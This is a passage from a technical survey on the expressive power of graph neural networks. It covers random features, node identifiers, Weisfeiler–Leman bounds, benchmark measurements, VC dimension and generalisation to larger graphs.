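Suppose all n vertices have drawn different random numbers. If each vertex passes its own number and its neighbours' numbers to the readout, the readout receives the complete list of edges and can compute any function of the graph.

Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, turned this into a theorem. For every graph invariant f on graphs with at most n vertices, and all ε, δ > 0, some message-passing network with random initial features and global readouts has an output X(G) with

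$$P\big(|f(G) - X(G)| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every such graph } G.$$

The proof uses the two-variable counting logic C²:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into cn² equal bins, where c is 2/δ rounded up, and let the bin of a vertex's random number be its colour. A layer of clipped ReLU units computes the bin correctly unless the number falls in a thin strip at the edge of a bin.
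2. If all colours are different, a sentence of C² describes the graph completely. It states that exactly one vertex has each colour, and for every two colours whether their vertices are adjacent. Each statement concerns at most two vertices, so two variables are enough.
3. For a yes-or-no target, join the descriptions of all coloured graphs with the answer "yes" by "or". By the theorem of Barceló and others, a network with readouts computes the resulting sentence.
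4. A real-valued target takes finitely many values on these graphs. Run one yes-or-no network for each value and add up the values, weighted by the answers.

For n = 6 and δ = 0.1 there are 720 bins. The probability that any of the 15 pairs of vertices shares a bin is at most 15/720, about 2%, and the strips add at most 5%. The network would be extremely large, since there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ graphs on six vertices whose colours are all different and drawn from a palette of 720. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is impractical and doubt that much smaller ones exist for arbitrary targets.

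Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026), in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, extend the result to directed graphs of fixed size with real-valued features on vertices and edges. The target function only has to be measurable, and the vertex and edge features can be unbounded. They also warn that trained networks may overfit to the random features and do worse on new graphs. They propose averaging over several draws of the random features as a possible remedy, and prove that the averaged networks are still universal.

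Abboud and colleagues tested random features on 600 pairs of graphs that encode logical formulas. The graphs in each pair are 1-WL-equivalent, but only one of the two formulas is satisfiable, so a deterministic message-passing network classifies exactly 50% of the graphs correctly. Graph convolutional networks with random features reached 96.6% to 98.0% accuracy, depending on the distribution of the features. A network on triples of vertices reached 99.7% and needed about 10 passes through the training data, while the networks with random features needed more than 100. But for a graph with 50 vertices, the network on triples stores 1,254,400 numbers per layer, compared with 3,200 for a graph convolutional network. A folklore-type network of order 2 stayed at 50%, although in theory it can separate the pairs.

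In a second dataset, they altered half of the pairs so that 1-WL could separate them. Networks with entirely random initial vectors stayed below 60% accuracy on the altered pairs, because these vectors no longer contained the vertex types. Networks with half of the entries random and half fixed classified both groups correctly.

### Fixed identifiers

Numbering the vertices from 1 to n gives them unique identifiers without randomness. Loukas (2019) proves in *What graph neural networks cannot learn* that message-passing networks with unique identifiers can compute every computable function of a connected graph, even without a readout. The proof requires layers that can compute any computable function, at least as many layers as the graph's diameter, and no limit on the length of the vectors. On a six-cycle numbered around the ring, vertex 1 receives information about edges 1–2 and 1–6 in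 the first layer, 2–3 and 5–6 in the second, and 3–4 and 4–5 in the third, which completes the graph.

This architecture does not make the output independent of the numbering, so the networks have to learn that in training. Loukas trained networks to detect cycles of length four. Without identifiers, they could not fit even the training data. They solved the task when every graph had the same identifiers, but did not generalise when the identifiers changed at random from graph to graph.

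Canonical identifiers, which agree on all copies of a graph, avoid this difficulty. *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features* (2022) derives from Loukas's theorem that a deep enough Graph Isomorphism Network with such identifiers distinguishes any two non-isomorphic graphs. But canonical identifiers already let one test isomorphism by comparing the numbered edge lists, so computing them is at least as hard as testing isomorphism.

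Even with identifiers, a network must grow with the graph to solve some problems. Let a network without a readout have d layers and vectors of length w, with about log n bits per entry, where n is the number of vertices. Loukas shows that computing the diameter requires the product dw to grow at least in proportion to n/log n in the worst case. Going from a thousand to a million vertices multiplies this bound by 500. For detecting a cycle of a given even length, the bound is √n/log n. Both bounds come from distributed computing, where they apply to processors that can send only a limited number of bits per round.

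### One network with random features for all sizes

The proof by Abboud and colleagues uses a number of bins that grows like n², so each graph size n needs its own network. Sato and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all graph sizes, but only for local patterns and bounded degrees. For any radius and any list of patterns, one network decides at each vertex, with high probability, whether the vertex's neighbourhood is on the list. Finitely many random values suffice because the neighbourhood has bounded size. With degree at most 3 and radius 2, it has at most 10 vertices and 45 pairs of vertices, so 4,500 equally likely values keep the chance that any two vertices share a value at or below 1%. In a graph with a million vertices, about 10,000 could still get a wrong answer.

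Networks with random features were trained to find the vertices on triangles in random 20-vertex graphs where every vertex has degree 3. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.908 on new graphs of that size and 0.926 on graphs with 100 vertices. Without random features it was 0.500 on both, the same as guessing.

Global properties are harder for networks with random features to compute. *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, as graphs grow, the probability that a single such network answers "yes" on a random graph tends to 0 or 1. According to *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (2024), this law requires restrictions on the weights and on the random graph model. Where it applies, no single network can compute the parity of the number of edges on graphs of all sizes, because if each edge is present independently with probability 1/2, the number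 is odd with probability exactly 1/2 at every size.

Nerem and colleagues study the mean output of networks that satisfy

$$|F(G,x) - F(G,x')| \le L\cdot \max_v \|x_v - x'_v\|$$

with the same constant L for graphs of every size. Networks with an averaging readout meet this condition if they pool by mean, maximum, minimum, or sum divided by n. Plain sums over neighbours meet it only when degrees are bounded.

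The condition limits how much tiny differences between random numbers can affect a network's output. Among 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, the closest two are typically about a millionth apart. If the two vertices with those numbers swap them, the output of a network with L = 10 changes by at most about 0.00001.

It follows that finitely many colours are enough. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into q equal parts and round every random number to the midpoint of its part. No number moves by more than 1/(2q), so the mean output changes by at most L/(2q), whatever the size of the graph. For L = 10, 500 colours keep the change within 0.01. With a finite palette, these networks can approximate any target that they can approximate on all sizes with continuous random features, although a smaller ε may require more colours.

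Nerem and colleagues took networks trained on the formula task of Abboud and colleagues and the triangle task of Sato and colleagues, and rounded every random entry to one of two values without retraining. On the formula task, accuracy fell from 97.90% to 97.83% with 64 random entries per vertex, and from 98.68% to 98.62% with one. On the triangle task, the area under the curve fell from 0.940 to 0.934 for graphs with 100 vertices.

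### Colours against trials

One can make up for a small palette by running the network several times with fresh colours. For two graphs whose mean outputs differ by at least Δ, Nerem and colleagues show that more than

$$\frac{8L^2D^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

trials per graph are enough to tell whether two sets of outputs come from the same graph, with error probability at most α. Here D is the largest distance between two possible features. The network with random signs has L = 2, D = 2 and Δ = 1/4, so 3,670 trials suffice for α = 1/3 at any graph size.

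For other pairs of graphs, the number of trials must grow exponentially. Nerem and colleagues construct such pairs from k sites, each with two special vertices. One is adjacent to all vertices of a copy of the two triangles, and the other to all vertices of a six-cycle. A binary tree of parity gadgets, taken from the CFI construction, connects the sites to one final pair of vertices. An extra leaf is attached to one vertex of the final pair in the graph $G_k$ and to the other in $H_k$. Both graphs have n = 20k − 5 vertices.

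The gadgets ensure that swapping the two special vertices at one site also swaps the final pair. $G_k$ and $H_k$ differ only because the triangles and the six-cycle at every site prevent this swap. A test that fails to distinguish the triangles from the six-cycle at just one site therefore cannot tell $G_k$ from $H_k$.

With q colours, all six vertices of a block get the same colour with probability $q^{-5}$, and this happens to both blocks at a site with probability $q^{-10}$. 1-WL then cannot tell the triangles from the six-cycle at that site. A trial gives information only if no site is hidden in this way, which has probability $(1-q^{-10})^k$. For s trials the chance is at most s times as large, and a test with error at most 1/3 needs it to be at least 1/3. Hence

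$$s \ge \tfrac13\,(1-q^{-10})^{-k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q^{10}\log(3s) \ge k, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q^{10}\log(3s) = \Omega(n).$$

The last form means that $q^{10}\log(3s) \ge Cn$ for some constant C > 0. With two colours this gives

$$s \ge \tfrac13\,e^{Cn/1024},$$

and with four colours the 1,024 becomes 1,048,576. Doubling the palette thus lets the graph be 1,024 times as large for the same bound on the number of trials. The proof allows C = 1/20. For a million vertices, two colours then need at least 5 × 10²⁰ trials, while for four colours the bound does not even rule out a single trial. It is only a lower bound, so four colours may in fact need many more. With 3n² colours one trial is enough, because all vertices then have different colours with probability at least 2/3.

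These pairs also show that the networks are not universal across sizes. The target function is 1 on every $H_k$ and 0 on all other graphs. For any network that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, we can round the random features to q colours. If the network's mean outputs on $G_k$ and $H_k$ differed by some fixed amount for every k, a fixed number of trials would separate all the pairs, contradicting the bound. The gap therefore tends to zero as k grows, and the worst-case error is at least 1/2. The result still holds if we restrict the graphs to degree at most 8, as in these pairs, or to diameter at most 2. For the diameter, we add one vertex adjacent to all others, and the same argument works.

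The result does not cover networks that violate the Lipschitz condition or repeat their layers. Nerem and colleagues mention Rosenbluth and Grohe's theorem that recurrent networks with random features can simulate every polynomial-time graph algorithm on connected graphs.

### Comparison with higher-order tests

For fixed numbers of colours and trials, and for every k ≥ 2, networks with random colours can separate some graphs that folklore k-WL cannot, and vice versa. The pairs $G_k$ and $H_k$ are examples that folklore WL separates and the networks do not. Folklore 2-WL distinguishes blocks that contain triangles from blocks that don't, and this distinction spreads up the tree to the final pair, so the test separates the graphs at every size. With fixed q and s, the random-colour networks fail to separate $G_k$ from $H_k$ once k is large enough.

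For the other direction, Nerem and colleagues start from two CFI graphs with n vertices that folklore k-WL cannot separate. They attach a path of t new vertices to every vertex, where t is log₂(3n²) rounded up. Because every vertex gets the same path, folklore k-WL still cannot separate the graphs. If each vertex is then randomly given one of two colours, the colours along a path form a random string of t bits, which serves as an identifier for the vertex at its base. For n = 100, the paths have 15 vertices, and the probability that any two of the 100 identifiers coincide is at most 4,950/32,768, about 15%. A network built for this pair collects the identifiers, reconstructs the original graph and outputs a positive value only if the result matches the first of the two. One trial per graph gives the right answer with probability at least 13/18, or 72%.

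Nerem and colleagues prove that, for any palette and any number of trials, adding one colour makes some new pairs of graphs distinguishable. They also prove that adding one trial does the same, even with only two colours.

### Detecting a fixed tree

Without random features, a message-passing network cannot detect a path with four vertices. With four colours it can, on graphs of every size. Nerem and colleagues adapt a method called colour coding, due to Alon, Yuster and Zwick:

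1. Every vertex draws one of four colours and stores the set that contains only this colour.
2. In each of three rounds, a vertex receives its neighbours' colour sets. It adds its own colour to those that do not contain it yet and discards the others.
3. After three rounds, a vertex that holds a set of all four colours is the end of a path with four vertices.

If the vertices on a path all have different colours, they must be distinct. A triangle has only three vertices, so no set can contain more than three colours, and the network never wrongly detects a four-vertex path there. Under a random colouring with four colours, a given four-vertex path gets four different colours with probability 4!/4⁴ = 3/32. With 50 independent trials, the chance of missing it every time is below 1%.

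The same method works for any fixed tree with k vertices. It uses k colours, a number of layers proportional to k, and vectors whose length is exponential in k. Keeping the chance of missing the tree to at most α takes $(k^k/k!)\log(1/\alpha)$ trials, rounded up. None of these numbers depends on the size of the graph.

Nerem and colleagues also trained networks to find bridges, the edges whose removal disconnects their endpoints, when the smaller of the two resulting pieces has a given number of vertices between 4 and 6. Networks trained on graphs with 16 or 32 vertices still worked on graphs with 512, and larger palettes of random colours improved the results. Without them, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

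### Random edges and structural features

Edges can also be randomized. Removing any one edge turns the six-cycle into a six-vertex path, and the two triangles into a three-vertex path and a triangle. 1-WL separates the two resulting graphs in two rounds. In *Probabilistically Rewired Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Qian, Manolache and colleagues (2023) train one network to choose the probabilities of adding or removing edges, and feed the changed graphs to a second network.

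If a message-passing network receives structural or positional features, such as triangle counts, its bound becomes 1-WL with those features as the initial colours. How much this helps depends on the features. The number of closed walks of length 4 at a vertex is 6 on an 8-cycle and 8 on a 4-cycle, so it separates an 8-cycle from two 4-cycles, which triangle counts cannot do. Even with counts of closed walks of every length up to ℓ, the test cannot separate a ring of 2ℓ + 2 vertices from two rings of ℓ + 1, because no walk of length ℓ or less can go all the way around any of these rings.

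## How much the bound matters in practice

Pairs that 1-WL cannot distinguish, such as the six-cycle and the two triangles, are rare. 1-WL identifies a graph if it distinguishes that graph from every non-isomorphic graph. It fails to identify only eight graphs on six vertices, which form four 1-WL-equivalent pairs. If each of the 15 possible edges is included with probability 1/2, the resulting graph is one of these eight with probability 680/32,768, or about 2%.

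Babai, Erdős and Selkow proved in 1980 that this probability tends to zero as the number of vertices n grows. Their argument uses little more than degrees:

1. After one round, the colour of a vertex is its degree. In almost every random graph, the few vertices of highest degree all have different degrees, so each has a colour of its own.
2. Take the 3 log₂ n vertices of highest degree, about 30 for n = 1,000. The next colour of any other vertex shows which of these 30 are its neighbours. Two vertices have the same pattern with probability about 2⁻³⁰, and there are fewer than 500,000 pairs, so all patterns differ with probability above 99.9%.
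3. Once every vertex has its own colour, one more round records the complete list of edges. Any graph with the same colour counts is then isomorphic.

The proof bounds the probability of failure by $n^{-1/7}$ for large n. This bound falls slowly, reaching 10% only at ten million vertices. But it applies to a procedure that stops when two of the highest degrees are equal. 1-WL continues after such a tie and fails less often.

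### Measurements on standard datasets

Molecules and social networks differ from random graphs, so the theorem does not show how often 1-WL fails on them. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) measured this on eleven datasets that earlier papers had used to promote stronger architectures. Zopf ran 1-WL for one to three rounds, starting from vertex labels where available, and counted the graphs whose colour counts were unique, among those with no isomorphic copy in the dataset. The accuracy ceiling is the accuracy of a lookup table that returns the most common label in each 1-WL class.

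| Dataset | Graphs | Identified, one round (%) | Identified, three rounds (%) | Ceiling, three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 32.3 | 96.3 | 100 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 94.2 | 100 | 99.8 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 88.6 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1,500 | 100 | 100 | 63.3 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

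The ceilings on the two IMDB datasets are low because many copies of the same graph carry different labels, not because of 1-WL. Only 42% and 19% of the graphs are unique. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (Subramonian, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports the same ceilings, 88.6% and 63.3%, for a perfect isomorphism test, so no deterministic function of the graph can do better.

Subramonian and colleagues also checked three citation networks, where the task is to classify individual vertices. With the vertex features as initial colours, one round of 1-WL distinguished any two vertices unless a symmetry of the graph maps one to the other.

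A high ceiling is weak evidence that a task is easy. If every graph has a 1-WL class to itself, the lookup table is always right, even for random labels. On PROTEINS, Böker and colleagues trained a Graph Isomorphism Network that reached 73.5% on new graphs, against a ceiling of 99.7%. Distinguishing more graphs can close almost none of that gap. Subramonian and colleagues found that knowing a graph's 1-WL class gives almost no information about the labels of graphs outside that class.

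Zopf also tested how well single-layer networks fit the datasets. A perceptron that received the colour counts after one round of 1-WL fitted 99.5% of NCI1, and a Graph Isomorphism Network fitted 99.3%. On REDDIT-MULTI-5K, training the same perceptron reached only 59.7%, although the colours allow 100%. Zopf also reports 100% on MUTAG for the single-layer Graph Isomorphism Network, which is inconsistent with the theory because one round of 1-WL permits at most 95.7%.

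Features that 1-WL cannot compute are not automatically more useful. On NCI1, counts of subgraphs with up to four vertices identified 17.1% of the graphs and allowed accuracy of up to 75.5%. One round of 1-WL identified 94.2% and allowed up to 99.5%, partly because it used the atom types.

### Where 1-WL falls short

Even if 1-WL distinguishes every molecule in a dataset, it may not determine the target for new molecules. Suppose the task is to count five-atom rings. A network can learn the right count for each training molecule by recognising the molecule, but this does not help with a new one. If both decalin and bicyclopentyl can occur, no message-passing network counts the rings correctly in both, because 1-WL does not distinguish them.

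According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), the 1-WL bound is the bottleneck for predicting molecular properties that depend on ring counts. For many vertex-classification tasks, according to the survey, the bottleneck is instead a lack of data or over-smoothing, in which the vectors of different vertices become alike as layers are added. The survey recommends checking which of these limits a task before using a stronger model. Molecules need only limited extra power. Morris and colleagues note that a large portion of molecules are planar, and folklore 3-WL is enough for those.

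1-WL can fail to distinguish highly symmetric graphs even when the network receives structural features. *Message Passing on the Edge* (2025) gives an example of two graphs, each with 16 vertices on a circle. One joins vertices at distances 1, 2 and 4, and the other joins vertices at distances 1, 3 and 4. In both graphs every vertex has six neighbours and lies on six triangles, so message passing with triangle counts as vertex features returns the same output for both. Triangle counts on the edges do separate them, because every edge in the second graph lies on two triangles, while in the first an edge of distance 2 lies on three and an edge of distance 4 lies on one.

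The BREC benchmark (Wang and Zhang, 2024) consists of 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish, so every deterministic message-passing network without extra features scores 0 on it. The table uses the breakdown in *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which uses "3-WL" for what this report calls folklore 2-WL.

| Group | Pairs | Pairs that folklore 2-WL separates |
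|---|---|---|
| Basic graphs, not regular | 60 | 60 |
| Simple regular graphs | 50 | 50 |
| Strongly regular and other highly regular graphs | 90 | 0 |
| Extension (graphs from other constructions) | 100 | 100 |
| CFI graphs | 100 | 60 |

Folklore 2-WL therefore separates 270 of the 400 pairs, or 67.5%. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* tests networks that receive positional encodings, which are vertex features describing where a vertex lies in the graph. Their results fall between those of 1-WL and folklore 2-WL. A single message-passing layer separated most of the pairs that folklore 2-WL can separate but 1-WL cannot, so the networks' ability to separate these pairs comes mostly from the encodings.

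Classical graph invariants can separate these pairs without a neural network. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026) applies a set of them to the pairs and finds that different invariants separate substantially different pairs, so a combination separates more than any one alone.

BREC scores are not always comparable across papers. *Enhancing the Utility of Higher-Order Information in Relational Learning* (2025), for instance, removes ten pairs that include disconnected graphs and uses the other 390. A score also doesn't measure how often hard pairs occur in an application, since the benchmark contains no easy ones.

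### Limited width, precision and depth

The networks that match 1-WL need long vectors, high precision or a small chance of error.

Loukas shows what happens when the product of the number of layers d and the vector length w is limited. The bounds for the diameter and for even cycles belong to a longer list:

| Task on a graph with n vertices | What must grow | At least in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
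| Detect a cycle of a given odd length | dw | n/log n |
| Compute the diameter to within a factor of 3/2 | dw | √n/log n |
| Find a shortest path, a minimum cut or a minimum spanning tree | d√w | √n/log n |
| Find a largest independent set or a smallest vertex cover | dw, if w is constant | n²/log² n |

Leaving constants aside, the lower bound on depth times width (dw) for odd cycles is about 6 for a molecule with 30 vertices and about 50,000 for a graph with a million. A network with ten layers and vectors of length 500 has dw = 5,000, which is well above the first bound but only a tenth of the second. The limit is therefore of no concern for molecules but severe for large graphs.

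These bounds for networks without a readout hold even when vertices have identifiers, so extra distinguishing power does not remove them. They are worst-case bounds, so a network with dw below the bound may still solve the problem on most graphs of a given size.

Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step*, study the resources a network needs to simulate a single round of 1-WL. Collecting the neighbours' colours takes one layer. Replacing each signature with a new colour is harder, because 1-WL looks up signatures in a dictionary that all vertices share, whereas the network must choose a colour from a fixed list without knowing which signatures occur elsewhere.

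If the network must never make a mistake and its weights may not depend on the graph, then on some graphs the number of layers d must satisfy

$$d \ge c\,\Big(D + \frac{m}{wp}\Big),$$

where D is the diameter, m the number of edges, w the number of entries in a message, p the number of bits per entry and c a positive constant. The proof places a long bit string in each of two distant parts of a graph. A correct round of renaming reveals whether the strings are equal, and checking equality without any risk of error requires sending about as many bits as the strings contain. For 100,000 edges and messages of 256 numbers with 32 bits each, m/(wp) is about 12. With 50 million edges it is about 6,100.

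Simulating the test takes far fewer resources if the network may fail with a small probability p_f. Each vertex applies the same random hash function to its signature and uses the result as its new colour. Cui and colleagues prove that one layer is enough if there are at least 3n²/(2p_f) possible colours for a graph with n vertices. For 10,000 vertices and a failure probability of 1%, that is 15 billion colours, so each message needs 34 bits. This construction uses on the order of log n random bits, compared with log² n for that of Aamand and colleagues, but Cui and colleagues do not show how to build the layer from ReLU units.

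If the number of colours is only proportional to n, a constant number of layers with messages of order log n bits is not enough in the worst case. Cui and colleagues prove all their lower bounds on specially constructed graphs, and leave open whether typical real-world graphs require as many layers or such large messages.

### Does the comparison measure what users want?

Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 18 people who work on graph learning. When asked what expressive power means, 13 mentioned telling non-isomorphic graphs apart and 6 mentioned approximating functions on graphs. Ten of the 18 thought the term should also cover mapping similar graphs to similar outputs. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave generalisation an average priority of 5.0 and expressive power 4.2. The sample is small, but the answers show that people use the same term for different properties.

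Whether 1-WL can tell two graphs apart is a poor guide for predicting how many edges must change to turn one into the other, because the test doesn't measure how far apart they are. Distances that refine 1-WL partly address this problem. For counting subgraphs, Subramonian and colleagues accept comparison with 1-WL as valid, since a network no more powerful than a test cannot count a pattern that the test misses. For other targets, the lowest error that a network limited by 1-WL can reach shows whether 1-WL is enough.

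The objection that training may not find the right weights is harder to answer. In almost all the graph benchmarks that Subramonian and colleagues examined, the similarity of two graphs' representations in a trained Graph Isomorphism Network was a better predictor of whether their labels agreed than the similarity of their 1-WL colour counts. Training had thus moved the representations away from the 1-WL colours and towards the labels. This is usually desirable, because a network that represents two graphs with the same label differently needs a more complicated last step.

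### How many examples a network needs

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of networks is. It is the largest m for which the class can label some set of m graphs with "yes" and "no" in all $2^m$ ways. The larger it is, the more training examples the standard theorems require before good results on the training data guarantee good results on new graphs from the same source.

*WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) shows that, on graphs with at most n vertices and finitely many labels, the VC dimension of wide and deep enough message-passing networks equals the number of 1-WL classes. It cannot be larger because a network always gives two graphs in the same class the same output, and it cannot be smaller because a large enough network can assign any value to each class.

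There are 208 unlabelled graphs with at most six vertices, and 1-WL divides them into 204 classes, so message-passing networks have a VC dimension of 204 on these graphs. Networks that distinguish all of the graphs have a VC dimension of 208. On larger graphs, the VC dimension is too large to give a useful generalization guarantee. 1-WL distinguishes all 823,065 trees with 20 vertices, so the VC dimension on graphs of that size is at least 823,065, while the NCI1 dataset contains 4,110 molecules.

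Without a limit on graph size, the VC dimension depends on the precision of the weights. According to *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024), even a network with one layer and one real parameter has infinite VC dimension, because a single real number can store unlimited information. With P weights of b bits each, a given architecture has at most $2^{bP}$ different networks. Labelling m graphs in every possible way takes $2^m$ networks, so the VC dimension is at most bP, or 32 for a single 32-bit weight.

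Bounds that use the number of 1-WL colours can be smaller. *WL meet VC* proves a bound that grows with the logarithm of that number and polynomially with the number of weights. For networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) proves a bound that grows with the square of the number of colours. Both guarantees are weaker for graphs with many colours.

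### When more power helps and when it hurts

An architecture that sorts graphs into more classes has a higher VC dimension, which by itself predicts worse results on new graphs. But in experiments, stronger architectures often do better on the same amount of training data. Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler–Leman at the margin*, explain this with the margin, the distance between the two classes being predicted.

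Each graph can be represented by a vector that counts how often each colour occurs in each round of the Weisfeiler-Leman test. The margin λ is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes' vectors. If all the vectors lie in a ball of radius r, the VC dimension of the classifiers that achieve this margin grows in proportion to r²/λ², regardless of how many entries the vectors have.

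A small example uses the four graphs on six vertices in which every vertex has two neighbours or every vertex has three. They are the six-cycle, two separate triangles, the six-cycle with its three long diagonals, and two triangles joined by three separate edges. 1-WL runs for one round on each graph, once without vertex labels and once with labels that mark whether a vertex lies on a triangle. Every resulting vector has length 6√2, or about 8.5, which serves as r.

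| What separates "yes" from "no" | Margin, no labels | r²/λ² | Margin, triangle labels | r²/λ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vertex has three neighbours | 4.2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| The graph contains a triangle | 0 | not separable | 5.2 | 2.7 |

Whether additional expressive power helps depends on whether the added information matches the target. The labels make an otherwise impossible task easy when the answer depends on triangles. If the answer depends only on degrees, the labels push graphs with the same answer apart, which shrinks the margin and doubles the bound.

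Distinguishing graphs may not help a classifier generalise unless a margin separates the classes. Franks and colleagues construct data in which 1-WL distinguishes every pair of non-isomorphic graphs with different class labels, but no linear classifier on the colour counts does better than chance outside the training set. They also show that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, pushes the weights of a message-passing network towards the solution with the largest margin. This partly answers the objection about training, because it identifies which of many possible solutions training tends towards.

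### Learning from small graphs

VC dimension and margins concern new graphs from the same source as the training data. If the new graphs are larger than any in training, the network must first be able to represent the target at all sizes, which fixed-size results do not guarantee. Nerem and colleagues point out that if the network cannot do this, no training method can make up for it.

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, by Solveig Wittig and others, gives conditions under which finitely many training graphs are enough for every size:

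1. There is a distance between inputs under which finitely many graphs come within any chosen r > 0 of every possible input. The distances based on optimal transport between colours have this property when features are bounded and the network's pooling is suitable.
2. The target changes by at most B times the distance between two inputs.
3. Some network approximates the target as closely as desired while a bound on its own rate of change, computed from its weights, stays at or below B.

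The training set then consists of graphs that come within r of every input, and the loss includes a penalty when the network's bound exceeds B. Take any new input x and the nearest training graph y. If the network F also changes by at most B times the distance, then

$$|F(x)-T(x)| \le |F(x)-F(y)| + |F(y)-T(y)| + |T(y)-T(x)| \le |F(y)-T(y)| + 2Br.$$

With B = 2 and r = 0.01, the error on a graph of any size exceeds the error on the training graph by at most 0.04.

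The method covers shortest paths from a given vertex, the cost of a minimum spanning tree and dynamic programming problems such as the knapsack problem, in which one picks items of the greatest total value within a weight limit. For shortest paths, a layer that pools by minimum can carry out one step of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, in which each vertex takes the smallest sum of a neighbour's current distance and the length of the edge between them. Wittig and others show that, for this algorithm, a suitable penalty on the network's weights substantially reduces the size of the training set needed.

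The guarantee is for the worst case, but it requires a carefully chosen training set instead of a random sample, and covering all inputs can take a very large number of graphs. The loss is an average over the N training graphs, so the error on a single graph can be up to N times the loss, and a larger training set requires a smaller loss for the same guarantee. The theorem assumes that training reaches this loss and does not prove that gradient descent will.
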